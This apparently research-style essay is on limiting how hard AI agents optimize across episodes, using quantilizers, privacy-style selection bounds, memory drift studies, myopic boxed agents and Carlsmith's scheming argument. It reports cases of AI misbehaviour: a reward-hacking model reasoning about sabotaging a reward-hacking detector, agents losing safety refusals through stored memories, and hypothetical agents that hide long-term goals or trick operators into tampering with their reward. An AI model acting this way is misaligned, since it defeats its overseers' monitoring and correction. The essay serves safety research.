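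The supplement directly compares single and staged selection. The task was to find the largest possible "admissible set", which mathematicians use to build large cap sets. In one variant, the researchers sampled programs only from the original prompt and kept the best. This is best-of-n with n up to about 2.5 million, so its factor is at most about 2.5 million, or 14.7 nats. None of its five runs found a full-sized set, while the complete system found one in two of its five runs. Five runs are too few for that difference to mean much by itself, but the single-selection variant also had clearly lower average scores. The researchers conclude that feeding winners back into the prompt was one of the two most important parts of the design.

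Another of their experiments shows how much the results depend on the base policy. They replaced the language model with random changes to the code and kept the selection. The search stalled far short of a full-sized set, even after more than 50 million programs. Selection can only pick from what the base policy produces, and random changes rarely produce anything useful. By the supplement's estimate, an experiment with two million programs takes two days and costs $800 to $1,400, so a small company could afford selection on this scale.

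*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a more capable system than FunSearch. It works on whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. A fast language model supplies many of the ideas, and a stronger one occasionally adds better ones. The system's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method requires. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

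The changes that led to the faster matrix algorithms took 15 mutations, or successive edits by the language models. If each had been the best of ten proposals, the sequence could be up to 10^15 times likelier than without selection. Picking once from several thousand independent samples would give a factor of only several thousand. The 10^15 figure is a rough illustration, because AlphaEvolve keeps many programs in its database and doesn't always continue from a single winner. For many of the mathematical problems, though, the search was explicitly staged, with each new search program starting from the best construction that the best earlier program had found. Novikov and colleagues call this process crucial for beating the previous records.

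*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives the general reason for working this way, which is that people rarely discover an algorithm in one step.

 The stored programs and their scores, as the *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explain, give the language model a direction to improve in.

By 2026 this was routine engineering. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to customers with hard optimization problems (*Overview of AlphaEvolve*), and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to encryption code on Google's own chips. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve, an open-source version, to search for matrices that avoid certain patterns. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces another open-source version and compares it with competing systems on equal budgets.

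These engineers want an extreme result and write a scoring program that checks for it; they aren't trying to get around a limit. With cap sets, the check covers practically everything anyone cares about, so strong selection can do little harm. Novikov and colleagues also take precautions where a score might be incomplete. They round the numbers in each matrix algorithm before scoring it, so that an almost correct one can't win through numerical error, and they can have a language model grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity. The risk is greater when somebody uses the same loop on work like the grid's software, where the score leaves out the blackout. A limit on each call to the model would not reduce that risk.

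### Why private selection does not carry over

Privacy researchers study a similar problem. An analyst trains a model on confidential records with many different settings and publishes only the best version. Each run satisfies ε-differential privacy, but choosing between the runs can reveal more about the records. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (Liu and Talwar, 2018) notes that with a fixed number of runs K, the privacy loss of the winner can be as high as Kε. The winner scores badly only if all K runs do. Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of a bad score by e^ε in every run, and so multiply the probability of a bad winner by e^(Kε).

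That worst case is rare. *The Target-Charging Technique for Privacy Accounting across Interactive Computations* (2023) shows that if the analyst accepts a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, the loss is at most a constant times ε × log(1/δ), however many candidates there are.

Liu and Talwar get a guarantee with no such exception by making the number of runs random. After each run, the analyst has probability γ of stopping and publishing the best result so far. The average number of runs is 1/γ, and the privacy loss is at most 3ε, whatever γ is. With ε = 0.1 and an average of 1,000 runs, the loss is at most 0.3, whereas the loss from a fixed 1,000 runs could be 100.

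To see why, let p be the probability that one run gives a particular result, p₀ the probability that one run scores higher than that result, and p₁ the sum of the two. The analyst publishes the result with probability

γp / [(γ + (1 − γ)p₀) × (γ + (1 − γ)p₁)].

Changing one record changes each of p, p₀ and p₁ by a factor of at most e^ε. Each affects one part of the expression, so the whole changes by a factor of at most e^(3ε). *Differentially Private Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2026) uses a version whose exponent can be brought close to 2ε, and Liu and Talwar show that the factor of two is unavoidable. The 2026 paper also cites later work on the problem by Papernot and Steinke and by Cohen and colleagues.

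Keeping the cost within a small multiple of one run's, however many runs there are, isn't enough for a lifetime mildness budget, because it doesn't limit optimization. Dividing the same formula by p gives how many times likelier a result is to be published than to come from a single run. For a very rare result with the highest possible score, p₀ is zero and p₁ is almost zero, so the ratio is close to γ/γ², or 1/γ. With an average of 1,000 runs, selection can make that result nearly 1,000 times likelier, about as much as a fixed 1,000 runs could.

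Differential privacy compares a procedure's outputs on two neighbouring datasets. Both outputs have gone through the same selection, so most of the selection's effect cancels. Mildness compares the selected result with a fixed base policy that involves no selection, so the full effect of selection remains. For example, a search for cap sets uses no personal data, so its ε is still zero after a million samples, but it selects as strongly as any other search.

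The theorem would be useful to a designer who already trusted running the base policy a random number of times and keeping the best result. If the agent's probabilities in each run were within a factor of e^ε of the base policy's, in both directions, they would still be within a factor of e^(3ε) after the same selection was applied to both. But the designer would have to accept the best of about 1,000 base-policy results. In the grid example, the deployed version would then have about a 9% chance of having no protective shutdowns.

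## Influence carried forward by memory and by the world

One episode can shape the next even if nobody selects among runs. The agent may have written something down, training may have changed its weights, or its actions may have altered the world and the people in it. To add up divergence over a lifetime, we have to decide whether to compare the agent with a base policy that has the same memory and surroundings or with one that starts afresh.

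### Four routes from one episode to the next

The simplest way to carry influence forward is a file of notes. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave language models a file of strategies and code, which each model revised as it worked through a series of problems, with its weights unchanged. One series was 100 rounds of the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers into an expression equal to 24. GPT-4o solved 10% of the puzzles with a plain prompt and 19% with the full instructions but an empty file. With the file in use, it solved 99%, because early in the series it had stored a short Python program that tried every combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and only improved from 12% to 14%.

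If a developer deletes the file, GPT-4o should fall back to about 19%. But deleting a file doesn't undo anything an agent did while following its notes, or remove copies of the advice that the agent left elsewhere, such as in a code comment.

Weight updates are a second route. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *No Time Like the Present*, train an agent during its episodes on text from those episodes, so each update changes the policy that writes the next training text. This helps while the agent keeps meeting new information, but when it gets stuck, it trains on its own repetitions and drifts further. To counter this, they give less weight to phrases that earlier updates already contained, which raised success by up to 5.0 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.9 on another. A developer can erase the training by restoring the old weights, but the records of the finished episodes usually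 survive, and training on them again would probably teach the network much the same thing.

The agent's files and the institutions around it can also carry influence forward. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, describes learning as an update to the agent's weights, to the notes and skills it keeps outside them, or to both. Its tasks include 19 simulated workplace applications, where the effects of one assignment persist into the next. In a real company, a backup can restore last week's calendar but can't undo a meeting that people have already held. If the electricity company adopts the agent's looser thresholds as its written standard, its engineers will keep applying that standard after the agent is gone.

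Resetting an agent between episodes does not undo the changes it has made to people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) was an early study of this kind of influence, using a simulated news recommender. A recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its users like, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Some of the recommenders used population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. This repeated selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. At the same level of accuracy, these recommenders also changed their users more than those trained without it.

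Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so their result concerns how much selection strengthens it, not how far real recommenders change people. They also tried moving each learner between separate copies of the environment so that it would rarely encounter the effects of its own actions. This worked in two toy problems but not in the recommender simulation.

### A note that changes ninety-nine episodes

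In a *history-conditioned* comparison, we give the base policy the agent's actual memory and surroundings at every step, then compare their probabilities for the next action. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, use this comparison in what is probably the closest published model of a lifetime limit. They treat the agent's life as one long episode, an unbroken sequence of actions and observations, and condition both policies on everything that has happened so far. Their KL divergence is the amount of evidence an observer could expect to gain that the agent, rather than the base policy, had chosen the actions. (They take the maximum over everything the agent might observe.)

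In a *fresh* comparison, the base policy starts every episode with an empty memory, whatever the agent has stored.

Suppose that in its first episode, the agent that maintains the grid's software can write itself a note advising it to loosen any threshold that trips often. The base policy writes this note one time in ten. The note ranks among the best choices for the written goal, so a 0.1-quantilizer always writes it. From episode 2 to episode 100, the agent reads the note but follows the base policy exactly, without optimizing. The base policy loosens a threshold in half of all episodes if it has read the note, and in 1% of them if it hasn't.

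Writing the note costs ln 10, or 2.30 nats, under both comparisons. After that, the history-conditioned charge is zero, because the base policy with the same note would behave identically. The fresh charge for each later episode is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99) ≈ 1.61 nats.

| KL divergence, in nats | History-conditioned | Fresh |
|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, when the agent writes the note | 2.30 | 2.30 |
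| Each episode from 2 to 100 | 0 | 1.61 |
| Lifetime total | 2.30 | about 162 |

The two totals differ because one compares the agent with a base policy that keeps its notes, and the other with a base policy that starts every episode with an empty file. The agent loosens a threshold in 49.5 episodes on average. The base policy that keeps its notes does so in about 5.8, since one in ten of its lifetimes contains the note, so the agent's figure is less than ten times as high. The quantilizer's cap on maximum divergence in episode 1 guarantees this, because no later choice adds to the log-ratio. A cap of 2.30 nats on KL divergence alone would not guarantee it. The base policy that starts with an empty file loosens a threshold in only about one episode, so the agent does so about 50 times as often.

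The history-conditioned total is reassuring only if the designer trusts the base policy over a whole lifetime with its memory intact. Suppose any ten loosened thresholds are enough for a blackout. A base policy that keeps its notes then causes a blackout in about one lifetime in ten. If it started each episode with an empty file, it would cause a blackout in about one lifetime in 14 million. Tests run only from fresh starts would therefore have given no warning of the higher rate.

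### What each comparison leaves out

Under the history-conditioned comparison, the penalty for writing a note depends on how unusual it was to write it, not on how many episodes it goes on to influence. The same note would still incur a penalty of 2.30 nats if it changed the next 10,000 episodes. The agent also incurs no penalty for following a bad note that someone else put in its memory, provided the base policy would follow it too.

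The fresh comparison has the opposite fault, which is that it charges for ordinary learning. In the Game of 24, the version of GPT-4o with an empty file gives us a fresh base policy. If we treat the success rates as probabilities, the change from 19% to 99% implies a KL divergence of at least

0.99 × ln(0.99/0.19) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.81) ≈ 1.59 nats

per puzzle, or about 159 nats for the series. The dangerous note ran up about 160 nats in its 99 later episodes. A lifetime limit tight enough to stop the agent from following that note would therefore also stop GPT-4o from reusing a harmless script. The charge can even be infinite, for example when an agent opens a file by a name that a base policy with no memory could never produce.

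A designer could apply the fresh comparison only to actions that seem important for safety, such as loosening thresholds. This would allow the script, but someone would have to list those actions in advance, and much of the appeal of limiting divergence was that it also covers harms nobody listed.

Comparing the agent with a base policy that has an empty memory can miss influence that travels through the world. Suppose the agent loosens a threshold on Monday and writes no note. On Tuesday, the base policy faces the same loose threshold as the agent and may respond in the same way, in which case the penalty is zero. To count this influence, we would have to place the base policy in the world as it would have been without the agent. A simulator can provide that world, but nobody can observe it for a real grid.

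Researchers who design penalties for side effects have faced a similar choice. They usually compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, either from the beginning or since the previous step. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains that if the comparison starts at the beginning, the agent may undo its own work once it has collected the reward. On the grid, it might repair a sensor and then break it again. Starting from the previous step removes this incentive.

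However, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) points out that an agent compared with inaction from the previous step is not penalized for side effects that inaction would also have caused. In a moving car, doing nothing may mean leaving the road. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. The history-conditioned comparison has a similar weakness when the base policy would ordinarily respond to the present situation in a harmful way.

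A compromise is to penalize the agent once, when it writes the note, and include the note's expected later effects in the penalty. *Low impact agency* (2023) discusses a method of this kind for side effects, which simulates what an action leads to if the agent does nothing afterward. The simulation has to run long enough to include delayed effects. With a window of ten episodes, the penalty for the note about thresholds would be 2.30 nats plus about 16, and the note's effects in the other 89 episodes would not be counted. The designer would also need a good forecast of how the base policy behaves with the note, which may be about as hard to get as a test of its whole lifetime.

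### How much agents learn with frozen weights

Memory can change an agent's performance more than training does. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, using 109 tasks from four settings: a code repository, a set of everyday apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. Their agent ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Every attempt began in a fresh copy of the environment, so earlier attempts could influence later ones only through memory or weights. For each task, they scored the first round of attempts, before the agent had learned anything from that task.

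| What carries over between tasks | Mean success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight updates from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Records of earlier attempts, weights frozen | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The figures for memory come from the best of four rules for choosing which attempts to keep. That rule kept only successful attempts and stopped adding new ones once the space was full.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also counted the actions the agents took during each task. With memory, the agent spent fewer steps looking up code and documentation, as one would expect if it had learned them on earlier tasks. But it also skipped checks that each new task still needed. On the last database task in one series, the agent without memory ran a test query in all 16 attempts, and the agent with memory ran none. All 32 attempts failed, so the query made no difference to the score. When the researchers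 combined memory with reinforcement learning, much of the checking returned. The missing queries are a real change from how the model behaves when it starts fresh, although the experiment didn't measure harm.

The main measure in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is gain, the difference in reward between running a system on a problem with its accumulated experience and running it on the same problem without that experience. Across six fields, the best system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, which beat systems with dedicated memory software. It gained 25.4% of the improvement still open to it. Experience also often made results worse. In one task, a database changed its format halfway through, and agents tended to stick to early beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

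*Continual Learning Exam* also keeps the weights frozen. The best of its 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of 600 levels when it could revise a failed submission after feedback. Feedback and revision together added a median of 5.3 percentage points, but we can't attribute that gain to memory, because the agent also got a second try.

Like the Game of 24 experiment, all these experiments measure learning, not whether the behaviour becomes less safe. They show that stored experience can make a frozen model behave very differently from a fresh copy, so the choice of comparison matters in practice.

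### Whether safety behaviour drifts

Other researchers have tested this directly, in effect by applying the fresh comparison to a few behaviours that matter for safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent that improves itself becomes harmful in ways nobody intended. One of their agents, built on the large coding model Qwen3-Coder-480B, initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then spent three rounds on ordinary programming problems and summarized its strategies. With those strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, it refused only 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

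If the base policy is the same model, the fresh comparison shows that failing to refuse became 76 times more likely, a log-ratio of 4.3 nats. Under the history-conditioned comparison the divergence is zero, because the base policy has the same strategies in its prompt and also refuses only 54.4% of the time. I think this is the strongest evidence against relying on the history-conditioned comparison alone, at least when the base policy is a language model that tends to follow whatever is in its memory.

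A base policy that imitated careful people might read the same strategies and still refuse.

Shao and colleagues tried adding an instruction to treat memories only as references. Refusals rose to 66.9%, still far below the original rate.

In a second test, the researchers wrote records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. In more than 60% of cases, leading models with access to these records, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that matched past successes but worked against the user or the business. Without the records, no model did so in any case. They designed the records to bring out this behaviour, so the test shows that it can happen but not how often it would happen in practice.

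In the same study, one simulated customer-service agent ran for 100 rounds. Its behaviour on ten test questions stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get good ratings. This is similar to the example of the note because one episode changed many later ones, but a single run with ten questions is thin evidence. When models trained their own weights instead, safety declined gradually. A round of corrective training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the self-training.

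Memories can also do damage when an agent applies a true fact where it isn't relevant. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored personal traits such as impatience or cost-consciousness in agents' memories, then gave the agents professional tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The traits still changed the settings that agents chose when they called software tools. Across eight models, the rate of degraded settings was between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Because the comparison agents also had memories, the difference must come from the content of the memories rather than the extra text. Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so everyday rates are probably lower.

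Changes in an agent's work over time make it harder to show that safety gets worse as harmless memories accumulate. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on a mailbox from the energy company Enron, from the period when it was heading for collapse. Violations such as leaked private information accumulated whether or not the agent had a memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

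They therefore saved copies of the memory at regular points and tested the agent with each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it store the answers. They counted a violation only if the agent without memory handled the same request safely and the unsafe content could have come from the stored material. In two simulated offices, a medical practice and a university registry, the violation rate rose as memory grew and reached about 0.3 to 0.5 for designs that search widely through old material. The researchers had picked requests prone to cause trouble. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but rose in the same way.

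The upward trend mostly persisted when the past interactions were shuffled, so the main cause seems to be the amount of stored material. This is a problem for a history-conditioned budget, because each stored item may be ordinary and storing it would have used little of the budget. With the refund, an auditor could at least identify one episode and count it against the budget.

The same pattern appeared in agents that work directly on a user's computer. Al-Tawaha and colleagues planted unique passwords in the files of two such systems, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and checked whether the passwords turned up in the agent's replies, files or logs. They tested four models with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes in memory. In all seven combinations of model and system tested, the agents exposed passwords more often when their memory was longer, and no agent flagged the problem. The exact rates are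 uncertain because there were only 20 test tasks.

In the simulated offices, a memory design that kept only recent interactions hardly got worse. Its violation rate mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.2 however long the agent had been working. A memory that expires limits how many later episodes any one note can affect. If the note about thresholds disappeared after ten episodes, its later effects would come to about 16 nats under the fresh comparison instead of 160. But the agent would also forget useful things, and any threshold it had already loosened would stay loose.

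## When training rewards looking past the episode

A per-episode limit is safer if the agent has no reason to use one episode to improve its results in another. Suppose loosening a threshold slightly lowers the grid agent's score for the day, because the change fails a test, but reduces shutdowns in every later episode. As in the blackout example, the base policy chooses a loose threshold one time in ten. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks its options by today's score never loosens a threshold, because loose thresholds are the worst tenth of its options. If it ranks them by lifetime score instead, loose thresholds are the best tenth, so it always chooses one. After ten requests, the agent using today's score has left every sensor working, while the agent using lifetime score has set up the blackout, even though both kept to the same limit in every episode.

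An agent may act to raise its lifetime score because it plans ahead. Training can also produce this behaviour in an agent that can't plan, by keeping the learners whose earlier actions happened to leave them in a good position.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own past

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test for this. At each step, an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that choice and on the one it made the step before:

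| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more on the current step but lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −1/2.

A learning algorithm usually multiplies later rewards by a *discount factor*, γ. Cooperation is worthwhile here only if γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to zero, so the algorithm counted only the current reward and the agent should always have defected. If we think of each step as a tiny episode, a designer wants the agent to defect, because that shows it isn't giving up reward now to gain more later.

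The agent was a single adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. It had no memory and couldn't see its previous choice. *Reward-seeking* commonly means behaviour aimed at the reward or at the people and programs that grade it, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) doesn't apply the term to systems that exploit a reward without understanding their situation. This agent understood nothing, so any cooperation had to come from the training.

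In a second test, the learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable on the next step. That prediction raised its expected squared error by about 0.25 at first but reduced its error later.

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Learners under population-based training, which repeatedly copies the best learners, often failed, even though the reward and discount factor were unchanged. Failures were more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusually cooperative learner, and with more frequent copying, which gives that learner more chances to spread.

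### Why selection favours cooperation

One cause is that selection can be based on rewards over a longer period than the learner optimizes for. If selection compares learners after several steps, those that cooperated earlier have already received the benefit. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer algorithm that adjusted each agent to raise its total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than one.

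Population-based training produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step, so there must be another cause. Krueger and colleagues suggest that it is a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. For a learner that cooperates with probability c at every step, the expected reward is

c − c/2 − 1/2 = (c − 1)/2.

The first term is the benefit of having cooperated last time, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. A learner that cooperates 90% of the time gets an average reward of −0.05 on a single step, while one that cooperates 10% of the time gets −0.45. Selecting learners by their reward on one step therefore still favours the one that cooperates more often.

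A new defector does well only briefly. In an example from the paper, five learners all cooperate and score 0. One starts defecting and earns 1/2, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. On the next step the defector earns −1/2, because it defected on the previous step. If we continue the example by hand, with no other changes in behaviour, all five are cooperating again after five rounds of selection.

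The correlation can have this effect without selection among learners. The researchers' version of *Q-learning* keeps a running average of the reward for each action and takes the action with the higher average, apart from occasional random choices. With γ at zero and no outer loop, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of the main experiment's five runs.

If half of the agent's previous choices had been cooperation and half defection, defecting would have averaged 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would have defected. But during a run of cooperation, a random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. The agent then defects repeatedly, earning −1/2 each time, until defecting averages less than cooperating.

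In the runs where cooperation lasted, both averages stayed near −0.07. This means about 7% of cooperations followed a defection, and about 43% of defections followed a cooperation. Since the agent switches equally often in each direction, it must have cooperated about 86% of the time, which fits the observed range.

Only 10 of 30 runs ended in lasting cooperation. In all 10, the researchers had given the agent one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous choice to "cooperate". Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect. But the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps, so a developer can't assume that more training will remove it.

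### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves learners between copies of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. If the previous occupant cooperated with probability p and the newcomer cooperates with probability c, the newcomer's expected reward is p − c/2 − 1/2. This falls as c rises, so selection favours defecting.

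In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. It also stopped every Q-learning agent from mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every step, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. Perhaps a learner in such a small group often followed a copy of itself.

Context swapping failed in the news recommender simulation, where its main effect was to slow the learning of recommenders trained without selection. Krueger and colleagues think it doesn't suit this environment because each copy adapts to its own group of users and is then moved to a group with different interests. Companies that deploy the same agent in several offices could have the same problem.

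The recommender results also suggest that results from weak learners can be falsely reassuring. Population-based training changed users less than ordinary training did at low accuracy, and changed them more only once accuracy passed 60%.

### An agent with nothing to gain outside the episode

A designer could instead try to build an agent for which only the current episode matters. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent of this kind, called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text, types replies and gives it rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining rewards are zero.

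BoMAI chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. To gain power in the outside world, it would need the operator to leave the room and do something for it, but by then the episode's rewards are final, so that power is useless to it. BoMAI remembers every earlier episode, but memory alone doesn't give an agent a reason to look past the current one.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor. The mentor takes over whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from them, which happens less and less often.

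The proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include the true world and the mentor's true way of acting. Considering these hypotheses would require simulating the entire world, so nobody could build the agent as described. The safety argument also assumes that no information leaks out of the room and that nobody tampers with the computer.

Even with a perfect room, the agent might misunderstand where its reward comes from. The operator types a number and the computer stores it. As long as the typed and stored numbers match, the agent can't tell which one is its reward. If it believes the stored number is its reward, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting a process that alters the computer's memory after the episode.

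Cohen and colleagues address this by making the agent favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. They assume that any accurate hypothesis in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true one. Under this assumption, a strong enough penalty on memory can bring the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless hypotheses arbitrarily close to one. They do not prove when this will happen. They offer only informal reasons for optimism about the period before then, mainly that the agent should learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards.

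Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) offer some preliminary evidence for the memory assumption in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. They compared the smallest networks that did well on ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer had 8 to 20 units for tasks with two or three state variables and 400 to 1,600 units for tasks with 24. But the 400 and the 1,600 come from easy and hard versions of a walking task with the same number of state variables, so difficulty matters as well as size. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no such data.

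The agent could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator rewards it. Cohen and colleagues reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This reply is less convincing if the operator might unknowingly carry out the agent's plan, since the agent's answers are useful only if somebody acts on them.

The box removes a reason to influence later episodes, but it doesn't limit how hard the agent optimizes within each episode or prevent accidental influence on later ones. A mildness limit would still be useful inside the box, particularly if people act on the agent's advice every day. The box also isn't an option for the agent that maintains the grid's software, which can't do its job from a sealed room.

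### Goals that reach beyond the episode

BoMAI maximizes the episode's reward by definition. With a neural network, the developer chooses the reward but can't directly choose the goal the network learns. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded actions more likely but doesn't determine what objective, if any, the model forms. A model might care about its reward in the episode, the task itself, or something much longer-term.

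In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of the same work, Carlsmith distinguishes what a developer calls an episode, such as one game of chess, from the period over which training pushes the model to optimize. If training lasts from January to July, no update can respond to results that arrive after July, but updates to how the model plays one game may well respond to results from later games. In Krueger's tests, each step looked like a complete episode, but selection rewarded investment across steps. A developer therefore can't set the time horizon just by choosing where to put the resets.

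Even if no update responds to what happens after the episode, a model may learn a longer-term goal. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect gold coins for ten minutes. The goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time might earn the same reward, and training might favour it because it is simpler to represent. Evolution is a loose comparison, since it has never selected for effects a trillion years away, yet some people care about them.

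A long-term goal can also give an AI system a reason to behave well during training. Carlsmith calls a system a *schemer* if it seeks high reward in the episode in order to gain power later. A schemer that recognized Krueger's test could pass it by defecting.

There are also reasons to expect goals to stay within the episode. Goals close to the episode's reward do well in training by design, and developers can look for situations where other goals lead to lower reward and then train against those goals. Carlsmith also thinks people are too quick to assume that a model that wants reward wants it over all time, when training may push it only towards reward in the current episode.

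There is little evidence on whether recent language models look past the episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward*, a 2026 LessWrong post, discusses how far a model that pursues reward would look. One reason to expect it to look beyond the episode is that it might count reward to any copy of itself as its own. The text models learn from usually treats all copies of a model as one thing with one name, and developers may strengthen this by training a consistent character.

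The post's main example is a model that researchers had deliberately made prone to *reward hacking*, or getting reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. When they asked it to write instructions for a program that detects reward hacking, it reasoned about how to subtly weaken the instructions. The program would not have judged that episode, so the sabotage could only have helped in later ones. But this was one transcript from a model built to misbehave. The post also mentions evidence on the other side, that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single conversation.

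The post gives a near-future model that pursues reward a tentative 55% chance of caring only about the current episode, a 25% chance of looking further and hiding it during training to protect its goals, and a 20% chance of looking further without hiding it. These are one author's estimates, and they don't cover how likely a model is to pursue reward at all. Even so, a 45% chance of looking further is too high for a designer to assume that a reward-seeking model will treat each episode separately.

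### Training choices that make the limit safer

The post and Krueger's experiments seem to conflict on the effect of contact between episodes. In the post, contact helps to train out long-term motives, because when several copies of a model work on the same code and each earns reward only for its own part, a copy that stops to help the others scores worse. In Krueger's tests, contact between steps allows a model to gain more reward later by giving up some now.

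Whether training rewards investing in later episodes depends on which learner gets the benefit. If the benefit goes to a different learner, as in context swapping, training discourages investing. If it returns to the same learner or its descendants, selection encourages investing. When episodes are completely isolated, training does neither, so a model that already has long-term motives may keep them. Training against those motives is also risky, because a capable model might learn to hide them.

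Starting each comparison in a fresh environment helps only if selection scores very few episodes together. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose every learner starts with a random previous choice, and selection compares total reward over T steps. The expected total is

c × (T − 2)/2 − (T − 1)/2.

With T = 1, cooperating lowers the score. With T = 2 it makes no difference, and from T = 3 onwards it raises the score. If the benefit is larger, cooperating raises the score even with T = 2. In a version Carlsmith describes, an agent can take 1 for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent, and comparing agents over two days favours giving.

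A per-episode limit is therefore safer to rely on when each update uses only the reward from its own episode, and when developers compare versions of the agent on single episodes from fresh starting points. Developers should also run tests like Krueger's on the exact training setup they plan to use, since changing the population size or starting conditions can change the result. Carlsmith argues that long episodes and deliberate training on long tasks also affect the chance that a model ends up with goals beyond the episode.

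Some of these choices conflict with what customers want. An electricity company would naturally keep whichever version of its agent had the fewest outages over a month. If the agent handles one request a day, this method scores about thirty episodes together, so it rewards a version that uses Monday's request to make Tuesday's easier. The company could still select this way, but it would need to limit how hard the agent optimizes over the whole month as well as within each request.

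## Adding up a lifetime total with composition theorems

To limit its agent over a whole month, the electricity company needs a rule for combining the divergence from every request. The simplest is to add up the maximum divergence allowed for each request. For an agent that departs only slightly from its base policy each time, this can greatly overstate the total, because the log-ratio is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Privacy researchers have a tighter rule that takes this into account. It also applies to some mild agents, but not to quantilizers.

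### From two datasets to two policies

If we replace one dataset with the agent and the neighbouring dataset with the base policy, privacy loss becomes the log-ratio that measures mildness.

| Differential privacy | Mild optimization |
|---|---|
| The procedure run on one dataset | The agent |
| The same procedure with one record changed | The base policy |
| A published output | An action, or a whole history |
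| Privacy loss | Log-ratio |
| ε, the cap on privacy loss | Cap on maximum divergence |
| Privacy budget | Lifetime budget |

Differential privacy limits how much more likely an output can be under one dataset than under another, and the limit applies in both directions because either dataset might be the real one. A designer who wants mild optimization mainly cares that the agent isn't much more likely than the base policy to do something harmful. A q-quantilizer limits only this direction, making no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base policy, so it satisfies a one-sided version of differential privacy with ε = ln(1/q).

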